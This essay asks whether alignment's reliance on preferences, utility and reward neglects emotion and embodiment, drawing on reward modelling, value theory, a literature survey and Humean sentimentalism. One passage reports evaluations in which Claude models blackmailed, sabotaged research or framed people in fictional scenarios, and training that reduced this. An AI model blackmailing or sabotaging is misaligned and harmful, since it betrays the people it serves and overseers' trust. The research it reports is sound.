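# Do Accounts of Human Values in AI Alignment Neglect Emotion and the Body?

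## How alignment research represents human values, and what emotion and embodiment mean

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. "Values" here means whatever people care about, from honesty to a child's safety to a night's sleep. A program cannot work with these directly, so researchers need stand-ins that a computer can store, compare and learn from data. The usual ones are preferences, utility functions and rewards, which come from economics and from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Critics object that these stand-ins leave out emotion and the body, where in their view valuing begins. Defenders reply that a number can represent anything people care about, including feelings. The dispute uses terms from both alignment research and the psychology of emotion,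 and a few of them, especially "reward", have different meanings in the two fields.

### Preferences, utility and reward

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the training data with the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's message about a late assignment. One reply advises the student to apologise, give a reasonable explanation and promise a new date. The other advises the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it. A person who reads both and picks the first has expressed a preference, which is a ranking of one option above another. People can state their preferences, or an observer can infer them from choices.

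A third reply, C, advises ignoring the email. The person's preferences are complete if they can rank every pair of replies, and transitive if ranking A above B and B above C always means ranking A above C. If preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the person ranks A first, B second and C third, scores of 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 100, 2 and 1, because the ranking determines only the order of the numbers, not the gaps between them.

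Choices among gambles show the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose the student is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then B must have utility 0.5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. People do not always meet these conditions. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a pair of experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

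Reward adds time. In reinforcement learning, a reward is the number a learner receives at each step, and training pushes the learner to accumulate as much of it as possible. The utility of a whole course of events is then the sum of the rewards along the way:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the situation at each step and a is the action taken in it. The sum is convenient but has a limitation, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with promises. Suppose the student promises by email on Monday to hand the work in by Friday. Whether handing it in on Friday keeps a promise depends on that email, and a reward function can account for this only if the description of Friday's situation includes it. A utility function over whole histories does not have this limitation.

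*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the word "reward" to the study of animal learning, and psychologists still use it in their own sense. *Emotion and prediction errors* (Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments on emotion and learning in which a reward is an objective outcome in the participant's environment, such as a sum of money. "Value" is more ambiguous, because in reinforcement learning it means an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means something people care about or a principle they hold. Only the alignment sense matters for the question of emotion.

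### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers of chatbots seldom write a utility function by hand. They collect comparisons like the one between A and B and use them to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output a single number for each reply. The fitting rests on an assumption about how people choose: each reply has an underlying score r, and people tend to pick the higher-scoring reply, with some noise. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability:

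P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 0, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability that a person prefers A is 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the scores, and Zeng and colleagues note that one has to fix the score of some reference reply before the rest have a unique solution.

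Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from people's choices. If 100 people compare A with B and 75 pick A, fitting looks for the scores that make these choices most probable. It does this by minimizing the average error, where the error for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A gap of 0 between the scores gives an average error of 0.69. A gap of 2 gives 0.63, because the model then gives A too high a probability, which produces a large error for each of the 25 people who picked B. The average error is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is about 1.10, where the formula gives A a probability of exactly 75%.

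The scores also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If 62 people in 100 prefer B to C, the gap between B and C is about 0.49. Adding the gap between A and B gives a gap of about 1.59 between A and C, so about 83% of people should prefer A to C. A working reward model does this across many prompts, and it can score replies that no person has seen because it calculates each score from the reply's text. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

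A 75 to 25 split can arise because everyone finds the two replies much alike and most lean slightly towards A, or because three quarters of the raters find B insulting and the rest find A grovelling. The formula yields a gap of 1.10 in both cases. Raters can report how strongly they feel, but according to Lambert, common practice reduces these reports to a winner and a loser. Meta included a term for preference strength when training Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

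Developers no longer rely only on people's comparisons of replies. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a language model reads a set of written principles and judges which of two replies fits them better. Other developers write rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade replies to a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator planning an exhibition on ancient mysteries, which requires, among other things, that the answer convey a sense of intrigue and mystery. A criterion can thus refer explicitly to a feeling, but the chatbot still receives only a choice between replies or a score in training.

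Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour instead of comparisons. It looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried this on language models. They took sample replies for adults and for children, described each by eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and trained a classifier to tell the samples from the model's own replies. The more a new reply resembled the samples, the more reward it earned. The main difficulty with inferring rewards is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A student who always writes polite emails may want the professor's respect, a good mark or simply to avoid trouble. The method in *The Alignment Auditor*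 (2025) therefore infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. The comparisons discussed above have the same problem, since choosing between A and B is also behaviour, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats language-model alignment as a whole in terms of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Affect, emotion and the body

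Affect is the general word for felt states, including moods, emotions, pleasure and pain. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who disagree about most other things agree that these states have valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant to some degree. Arousal is how activated or calm a state is. Some psychologists plot valence and arousal as the axes of a plane. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, but excitement is much higher in arousal. Distress is as high in arousal as excitement but is unpleasant. The student who sees the professor's name in the inbox is somewhere near distress, and moves towards relaxation after handing in the work.

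An emotion is an episode, such as fear or guilt, that usually has an object, as when a student dreads a particular email. On most accounts, moods last longer and often have no clear object. Most researchers hold that an emotion has several components. In the handbook chapter *Theories of Emotion for Human Affective Neuroscience*, Sander (2025) sorts theories of emotion into five families according to the component that is central to each.

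| Family of theories | Component it puts first | The student's dread |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | How the person assesses what an event means for them | "This could cost me the course" |
| Basic emotion | Expression | A tense, fearful face |
| Constructionist | Feeling | An unpleasant, agitated state |
| Motivational | The urge to act | Wanting to leave the email unopened |
| Bodily (or interoceptive) | Involuntary changes in the body | A pounding heart and a tight stomach |

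Each family of theories allows for the other components, so the differences are partly of emphasis, but they still matter for alignment. If the core of an emotion is appraisal, much of it could be expressed in words, and a language model that learns from text would seem well placed to pick it up. If the core is a change in heartbeat and breathing, text can at best describe it. The complaint that alignment research leaves out emotion therefore means something different coming from an appraisal theorist than from a bodily theorist.

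The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides philosophical theories of emotion into three traditions, which treat emotions as experiences, evaluations or motivations. It reports that all of these theories face counterexamples. The evaluative tradition is the most obviously relevant to values, because it holds that fearing a dog involves taking it to be dangerous.

Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, hunger and temperature. Embodiment means having a body whose needs and abilities shape how one thinks and what matters to one. A warehouse robot has a body in the sense that it has moving parts, but that doesn't settle whether anything matters to it because of them. Hunger, tiredness and pain count as affect because they are unpleasant, but some researchers don't call them emotions because the trigger lies inside the body. Critics who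 say that alignment research neglects the body may have these states in mind as much as fear or guilt.

Researchers also disagree about whether an emotion has to be conscious. Some hold that an emotion can influence behaviour without being felt. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that others would reserve the word for cases with evidence of conscious experience. On the stricter usage, a machine would not count as afraid merely because it behaved as frightened people do.

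### Preferring and valuing

Preferring and valuing are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preferring A to B" can mean at least three things: being disposed to choose A, liking A more, or judging A to be better all things considered. These can conflict in one person. The student may judge that the apology is best, enjoy the thought of sending the rude reply, and end up sending nothing.

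Valuing involves more than any of these rankings. To value something is to care about it, which involves feelings, attention and reasons as well as choice. Someone who values a friendship notices when her friend is unhappy, feels guilty after snubbing her, and can say what is good about the friendship. All this can be true even in a week when she faces no choice that concerns the friend. People also have many preferences that involve hardly any valuing, such as a preference for the window seat.

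Three students might all choose reply A for different reasons. One respects the professor, one is afraid of a bad mark, and one writes to everybody that way. Their comparisons are identical, so a reward model trained only on these comparisons will treat the students as alike. But after the marks are final, the frightened student may have no further reason to be polite, while the other two carry on as before. This example shows the practical side of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to preferentism, the view that preferences represent values adequately and that alignment means satisfying them.

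Defenders of preferences can fall back on what people would want if they were rational and well informed, rather than what they actually choose. Li calls the first ideal preferences and the second revealed preferences. Ideal preferences are closer to valuing, since a person who reflects has to consult reasons, but they are harder to observe and are still rankings. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a good enough ranking is all that an AI system needs.

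### Four meanings of "neglect"

The claim that alignment research neglects emotion and the body can mean four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The charge of neglect can mean that alignment papers seldom or never mention emotion or the body, which anyone can check by reading them. Such an omission isn't necessarily a fault. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for politeness, but a reward model trained on the professor comparisons will still give polite replies higher scores.

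It can also be a claim about lost information: emotions carry evidence about what people value that is missing from their choices and from external rewards. The 75 to 25 split shows how this might happen, since indignation and mild distaste can produce the same data. To establish that the loss matters, critics would have to show that measuring feelings improves predictions of what people go on to choose, or of what they endorse on reflection, over predictions from choices and outcomes alone. If they succeed, developers might only need to collect another kind of data and could keep the same mathematics.

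A more radical critic says that the accounts are wrong about what values are. This critic holds that valuing partly consists in emotional response, or depends on it, so a ranking describes at most an effect of valuing. Views on which values or moral judgements depend on emotional responses in this way are called sentimentalism. Better prediction would not answer the criticism, because a model could predict every choice a person makes and still misrepresent why anything matters to that person. The dispute is mainly philosophical, though evidence about people whose feelings are impaired is relevant.

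Finally, the charge can be that an AI system must itself feel, or have a body, to share human values. "Share" could mean that the system knows what people value, that it acts reliably on that knowledge, or that it cares about the same things itself, and the case for requiring feelings is quite different for each. The requirement does not follow from sentimentalism. Human colour categories depend on human eyes, yet a colour-blind chemist can learn from instruments and from other people which samples are red. Values might likewise depend on human feelings and still be learnable by a system that has none. One could also accept that preferences represent human values perfectly well and still hold that a machine without feelings would lack any motive of its own to respect them.

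## The charge that preference-based alignment leaves out the sources of valuing

Critics of preference-based alignment mostly accept that people have preferences and that developers can learn something from them. They object that a preference results from a longer process, and that a system which learns only the final ranking misses whatever produced it. Most of the philosophers and computer scientists who make this objection say that what is missing is reasons, while the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller says it is the body. Emotion plays a smaller part in their arguments than one might expect.

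### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferentism as four theses. These form a cluster of views, not a single theory, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

| Subject of the thesis | What preferentists hold | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| How people decide | People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | People err in systematic ways, and some of their values don't fit on one scale |
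| What rationality is | A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should judge AI systems by that standard | Rationality doesn't require this, and the standard is silent on which preferences are acceptable |
| Alignment with one person | The system should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, and they conflict from one context to another |
| Alignment with many people | The system should satisfy their combined preferences | The combined ranking may not match people's welfare or what they would find acceptable |

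The thesis about how people decide matters most for emotion. Alignment researchers seldom assume that people choose perfectly. Their usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of a choice c depend on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Suppose sending an apology has a utility 1 higher than sending nothing for the student with the late assignment. The student chooses at random if β is 0, sends the apology 73% of the time if β is 1, and sends it more than 99% of the time if β is 5.

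On this model, a student who dreads a professor's email and never answers it will look like someone who either has a low β or doesn't much want to reply, and neither description captures the dread. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that human errors follow patterns that random noise can't reproduce, such as giving a loss more weight than an equal gain.

Adding a richer theory of error creates another difficulty. If the signs of both β and the utility function are reversed, they cancel and every probability stays the same. The same behaviour therefore fits a person who tends to choose what she likes best and one who tends to choose what she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd readings. They would instead assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention,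 and give more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. This seems reasonable for chess moves, but applied to values it could count against emotion, since a choice made in grief or fright would usually weigh less than a calm one, even if it revealed more about what the person cared about.

### Preferences as the product of reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as "constructed, not basic". A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, and neither does a utility function that represents it. But predicting what someone would endorse in a new situation often requires knowing why she ranked the old options as she did. For example, the students all chose the polite reply but might behave differently once the marks were final. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an account of values should start with what gives rise to preferences.

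They find reasons there, including desires (to avoid pain, for instance), judgements (that a film is artistic enough to be worth seeing) and acts of will (such as resolving on a career). Most reasons involve what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling a remark "cruel" both describes and condemns it, whereas calling it "bad" only condemns it. "Preferable" is as thin a concept as "bad", because it also evaluates without describing.

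A defender of utility functions could accommodate this point by scoring each option for honesty, kindness, humour and so on, and letting the utility function weigh the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps but assumes that people can always trade one value against another. They give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A single number for each country can't represent this, because either the numbers are equal or one is higher.

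Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions in which people evaluate, commensurate and then decide. The student would judge the possible replies separately for honesty, politeness and effort, then settle how much each counts here, perhaps leaving some pairs of replies unranked, and then pick one. Dread could enter this model as a further evaluation, or by changing how much effort counts. But the evaluations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss are judgements of novelty, helpfulness and whether everyone could act the same way, which people can make with little feeling.

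Two of these researchers have since broadened the criticism with a larger group. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in preference data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Li adds that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, so someone with few options may stop wanting more. The usual response is to count only ideal preferences, free of distortions such as addiction. But somebody has to decide what counts as a distortion, and Edelman and colleagues argue that this can't be determined from the preferences themselves.

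Their alternative, "thick models of value", requires developers to commit to a view of what a value is. In one example, a language model interviews people about how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It moves past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" and asks what they would pay attention to when wording the response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. The interview captures attention, a part of valuing that comparisons miss, but it captures feeling only when people mention it.

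An interest in values can even lead researchers away from emotion. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) complained that researchers worked on the "A" of value alignment and neglected the "V". They warned against machines that imitate what people do or say, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when Twitter users taught it racist abuse. One remedy they describe derives ethical rules by logic, with the stated aim of eliminating reliance on moral intuitions. For example, a shoplifter can't consistently will that everybody in his position steal, because shops would then guard their goods and he could no longer get away with it.

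The argument that preferences have sources is persuasive, but it leaves open whether emotion is one of them. A sentimentalist would add that reasons themselves depend on emotional responses. Someone who doesn't accept that claim can agree with everything Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say about preferences and still want AI systems to learn values from calm argument alone.

### The evolved goals of bodies

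Miller's 2022 argument comes from biology. Alignment researchers ask people what they want or watch what they choose, and either way they learn only what the brain can express. But the rest of the body also pursues goals, at least in the sense that a thermostat does. It keeps temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within limits, repairs wounds and suppresses tumours. Miller calls these goals the body's values, and he points out that people are unaware of most of them, so they cannot report them.

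He imagines a woman training for a jujitsu competition who tells her robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it literally, and she couldn't say how much force her elbow can take before a ligament tears, but the robot has to know this anyway. Similarly, a self-driving car about to crash would need to know what its passenger most wants to protect, which might be the eyes and hands for a professor and the knees for a dancer. In a harder case, a teenager with anorexia tells her AI assistant that she shouldn't eat today, while sensors show a dangerously slow heartbeat. Some people, such as infants and patients in a coma, can't take part in preference learning at all.

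If Miller is right, collecting more comparisons won't help. Developers would need medical sensors and detailed knowledge of physiology, and he worries that general AI may be built before they have that knowledge. This worry seems too pessimistic, because a system could start with the general aim of keeping people healthy and learn the physiology as it went, much as doctors do.

Defenders of preference-based alignment also have an answer to most of the examples. The jujitsu student would prefer an intact elbow if asked, and the passengers would prefer whatever injuries did the least damage to their lives. The details of ligaments and impact forces concern how to satisfy those preferences. Defenders can account for even the anorexia case by appealing to what the person would want if she were well and informed. The answer works less well for infants. Asking what a baby would want if it were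 rational and informed is hardly different from asking what is good for the baby, and its body is among the best evidence of that.

It is also unclear whether bodily goals have any authority of their own. Miller allows that an AI system should respect a terminally ill patient's wish to die even though her organs are still working to keep her alive, and he asks whether it should side with the firefighter who risks his life for others. In the patient's case, what she cares about takes priority over her body's goal. The thermostat comparison also suggests that having a goal doesn't give that goal authority, since nobody is obliged to help a thermostat reach its set temperature. Similarly, evolution shaped human bodies to reproduce, but people who use contraception aren't mistaken about their own values.

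Bodily processes are therefore better treated as evidence about a person's interests than as values in their own right. Miller's most distinctive examples, such as defences against cancer, are also not closely tied to emotion, because nobody feels them. The claim that valuing begins in the body needs examples that people do feel, such as hunger and pain. Sarma and Hay's proposal to model the brain systems that produce human motives comes closer to covering such states.

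### A survey of 94 papers

How far alignment research equates values with preferences is partly an empirical question, which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to answer in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* by reviewing the literature. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems from human preferences and feedback, including those that introduced OpenAI's and Anthropic's early methods for language models. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, sorted them by number of citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, usually by choosing between two descriptions or marking the question as not applicable.

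The table gives the main results. "Agreement" is how often the annotators gave the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Question | Result | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | 79% did not | 75.1% | 0.25 |
| Are values preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% | 0.37 |
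| Are values measurable? | 90% treated them as measurable | 88.8% | 0.27 |
| Does the paper use utility maximisation? | 87% did | 84.2% | 0.43 |
| Is the account of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% | 0.07 |

Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at about 85%, but the 15 items for which they report it average about 70%. The alphas are low partly because annotators often agree by chance when most answers are the same. If two annotators each marked 90% of the papers "measurable" at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 88.8% is only a modest improvement on chance. Smart and colleagues also report a correction better suited to lopsided answers, which gives 0.78 for measurability but only 0.06 for whether an account of values is thin or thick. The figures on preferences, measurability and utility are therefore usable. But the finding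 that only 3% of papers have a thick account of values, which comes closest to the charge that the field ignores where values come from, is very weak evidence.

The sampling also favoured the result, because papers that cite the founding works of preference learning are likely to use it. Smart and colleagues themselves say that the 87% is unsurprising, since utility maximisation is built into the method. A sample that started from machine ethics or the philosophy of welfare would probably have looked different. However, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), another review, offers some independent support. It also found researchers using values, goals and preferences interchangeably, and found no work that explicitly tried to improve how people express them.

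Smart and colleagues also infer that the field is committed to the view that values are individual, static and reducible to a single scale. This doesn't follow from the methods alone. An engineer can fit a utility function without believing that people have one, just as a pollster can ask yes-or-no questions without believing that every opinion is a simple yes or no. One of the four starting papers, on how OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions, warned that the training matched the models to the preferences of particular labellers and researchers, not to human values more broadly.

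The survey's main limitation here is that none of its 13 questions is about emotion or the body. A "thick" account, as Smart and colleagues define it, places values in a social context, which it could do without mentioning feelings. Emotion comes up only in their discussion, where they mention Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which treats values as beliefs closely linked to emotions. They also borrow from Lisa Feldman Barrett the idea that instances of an emotion vary with the situation, and suggest that values do too. The results don't show how many of the 94 papers discuss fear, guilt or hunger. The survey therefore doesn't test the simplest version of the charge, that alignment papers seldom mention such things, though that version may well be true.

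### Written principles and reasons as a reply

The sample also stops in 2024, and training methods have since changed. Anthropic used to give its Claude models a constitution of separate principles. It has replaced this with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, arguing that a model must understand why it should act in a certain way to exercise judgement in new situations. This argument is very close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case against relying on bare preferences.

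Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report experiments that support this. They tested models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about the ethics of its decision, it fell to about 3%.

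Another method needed even less data. It used conversations in which a person had the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or fragments of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. The quality of the reasoning also mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude revised the advice to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

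In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Emotion does appear in many of these stories, which describe the AI character's inner monologue and "emotional processing" and show it keeping calm in difficult conversations or coping with self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether this emotional content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

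These results are good evidence that a model learns something from reasons that it doesn't learn from examples of correct behaviour. They only partly answer the charge of neglect. The tests measured whether the model avoided clear wrongs such as blackmail, and a model could pass them all while having a poor idea of what a particular user cares about. The feelings in the stories belong to a fictional AI, and nobody derived them from observations of human emotion. Rankings are also still in use, since Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to generate, among other things, rankings of possible responses for training later models.

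Some critics think that written principles repeat the original mistake. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "values-as-text" and object that it includes no view of what values are or how they fit together. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or only explaining the material. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a constitution that requires both helpfulness and harmlessness states a conflict without resolving it, and that matching the pattern of a principle is different from understanding it.

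These objections apply more to a list of slogans than to Anthropic's current document, which gives reasons and an order of priority for cases of conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also behaved better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But the models still gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe.

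The source of the principles is a more awkward problem. Opinion research has long found that people readily endorse abstract statements they have never thought about, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this finding to constitutions. Most people will agree that an AI should respect autonomy, but their agreement may reveal no more about what they value than a hasty choice between two replies would, and it might change with the wording of the question.

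Asking people for reasons in particular cases avoids some of this. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, discuss a user who types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both of the chatbot's replies ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator explained in writing that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky, and that its request to rephrase the question "in English" seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail, and would miss this emotional reaction, or the report of one.

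Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such explanations into general principles, group similar principles and summarise each group. They add principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave. In a survey, participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, and judged it more morally grounded. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard benchmarks, though the model trained on their constitution put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

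So text can carry information about feelings if someone asks for it. How much of that information is kept depends on the later steps. Bell and colleagues keep the principles from annotators' explanations that best predict the annotators' choices, so a feeling that never changed a choice would tend to be lost. The explanations they studied also dealt mostly with whether a reply was direct and correct, and much less with tone. An annotator will write that a reply seemed snarky only if she noticed her reaction and thought it worth mentioning, and most of the bodily processes that Miller has in mind can't be noticed.

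## The sentimentalist view that values depend on emotional responses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace preferences back to reasons, and sentimentalists trace those reasons back to feelings. If someone prefers an honest reply because lying is wrong, a sentimentalist would say that lying matters to her only because she or people in general respond to it with disapproval, guilt or contempt. Philosophers have defended this view since the early eighteenth century but disagree about exactly what depends on emotion. The answer affects what a representation of someone's values would have to include.

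### Hume's argument from motivation

The best-known argument for sentimentalism comes from David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgements can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people do.
3. Therefore moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

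Hume takes the first premise from common experience. People often do things because they think they are obliged to, and avoid things they think are unjust. If moral rules had no such influence, nobody would bother to teach them.

The second premise needs more defence. Hume holds that reason does only two things: it compares ideas, as in mathematics, and it discovers facts, especially about causes and effects. Neither moves a person who doesn't already care about the result. The student with the late assignment can work out by reasoning that blaming a classmate would succeed and would get the classmate into trouble. But if the student cares about neither the mark nor the classmate, these discoveries won't motivate the student either way. Hume adds that feelings and desires don't represent anything, so they can't be true or false. Since reason can only establish truth or falsehood, it can't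 produce or prevent a desire by showing that the desire is correct or mistaken.

To show where moral judgements do come from, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no wrongness until he looks into himself and finds "a sentiment of disapprobation". Hume also argues that wrongness can't simply be a relation that reason detects. An oak sapling that outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. The obvious objection is that the child chose to kill. Hume answers that the choice only causes the killing and leaves the relation the same. This answer is unconvincing, because reason can discover whether someone meant to kill, and people's moral judgements depend heavily on that fact.

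The argument from motivation has weaknesses of its own, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out. The conclusion follows only if moral judgements move people without any further desire. Reason might produce the judgement that lying is wrong, and that judgement might restrain only people who already want to act rightly, just as a storm warning can keep people indoors only if they want to stay dry. Hume gives no support for the stronger claim that moral judgements motivate by themselves.

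The second premise also fits badly with his other views. He holds that only experience can show what causes what, so he can't rule out in advance that a belief might cause a desire. Elsewhere he says that beliefs about future pleasure and pain do cause desires. Michael Huemer, a present-day rationalist, rejects the premise in *Moral Motivation*, arguing that reason sometimes produces moral judgements that motivate people independently of their desires.

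Hume's argument is therefore not a proof, though it is hard to imagine facts alone motivating a creature that was indifferent to everything. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that feeling enters into morality somewhere. Hume doesn't let every feeling count. He thinks people learn to set aside their own interests and to correct for how near someone is to them, so they can admire an enemy's good qualities or approve of a generous person who can't help anyone because they are in prison.

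### Three claims about emotion and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) begins with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A French handyman spends a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows, work that would normally cost more than 600 euros. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour suggests that the two men take a diving course together, which costs about 150 euros. Hoping for a return gift, the handyman says he would love to go but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone.

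Most people who hear this story have a negative feeling towards the neighbour and also think he behaved badly. Sentimentalists make three different claims about how the feeling and the thought are connected.

| Claim | Applied to the neighbour | What a critic may say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements consist of emotions, at least in part | To think he behaved badly is partly to be angry with him | The judgement is a belief, and the anger only accompanies it |
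| Moral facts depend on emotions | He behaved badly because people resent such conduct, or because it merits resentment | He behaved badly whatever anyone feels |
| Emotions are how people come to know values | Anger reveals that he took advantage of the handyman | Reasoning or intuition reveals it |

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A. J. Ayer thought that calling an act wrong was much like booing it, so he denied that such statements were true or false. On his view, there are no moral facts, and so none that depend on anything. Sabine Roeser holds that emotions give people knowledge of moral facts, but that those facts don't depend on what anyone feels. Scholars still disagree about Hume's view. Some read him as saying that a moral judgement is a feeling, and others that it is a belief about what would cause such feelings.

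Peter Geach raised a problem for the claim about judgements in 1965. Someone can say "If the neighbour behaved badly, he owes the handyman an apology" without disapproving of the neighbour. Yet "behaved badly" must mean the same here as in the plain accusation "The neighbour behaved badly", or nobody could infer from the two statements that he owes an apology. Allan Gibbard and others have replaced the simple disapproval in Ayer's account with more complex attitudes, such as accepting norms under which guilt and anger make sense. But Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, reports that philosophers are still debating how to solve Geach's problem.

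Alignment researchers can probably leave that debate to philosophers. A system could represent what people value without a settled account of what goes on in their minds when they use the word "wrong". The claims about facts and knowledge matter more, because they affect what the system should learn and what counts as evidence.

### Prinz: values as emotional dispositions

Jesse Prinz defends both the claim about judgements and the claim about facts. *The emotional construction of morals* (Prinz, 2009) summarises his book about what psychological states moral judgements are, what properties they refer to and where they come from. The body plays a large part in his answers. He thinks an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart, but that it represents whatever those changes have the function of detecting. Fear therefore represents danger, much as the noise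 of a smoke alarm indicates fire. Sadness represents loss, even when its only cause is a piece of music.

Prinz uses "sentiment" for a lasting disposition to have such emotions. A person with a sentiment against stealing tends to feel angry at thieves and guilty if she steals. When she hears of a theft and becomes angry, her anger is her judgement that the theft was wrong. On his account, an act is wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapprobation towards it.

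Because Prinz relies on dispositions, he can allow that people sometimes react in ways that don't reflect their values. A review of his book *The Emotional Construction of Morals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a parent who loves his daughter but, under stress, fails to respond lovingly to her demands. An AI system that inferred the parent's values from that one failure would be mistaken by Prinz's standard.

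The view leads to relativism. For almost any act, some people approve and others disapprove, so the same act can be both right and wrong. Saying that cannibalism is wrong for one person but not for another avoids the contradiction, but then a cannibal and his critic no longer disagree, since each correctly describes their own feelings. The view also seems to imply that slavery would become right if everybody came to approve of it, whereas most people would say that everybody had become worse.

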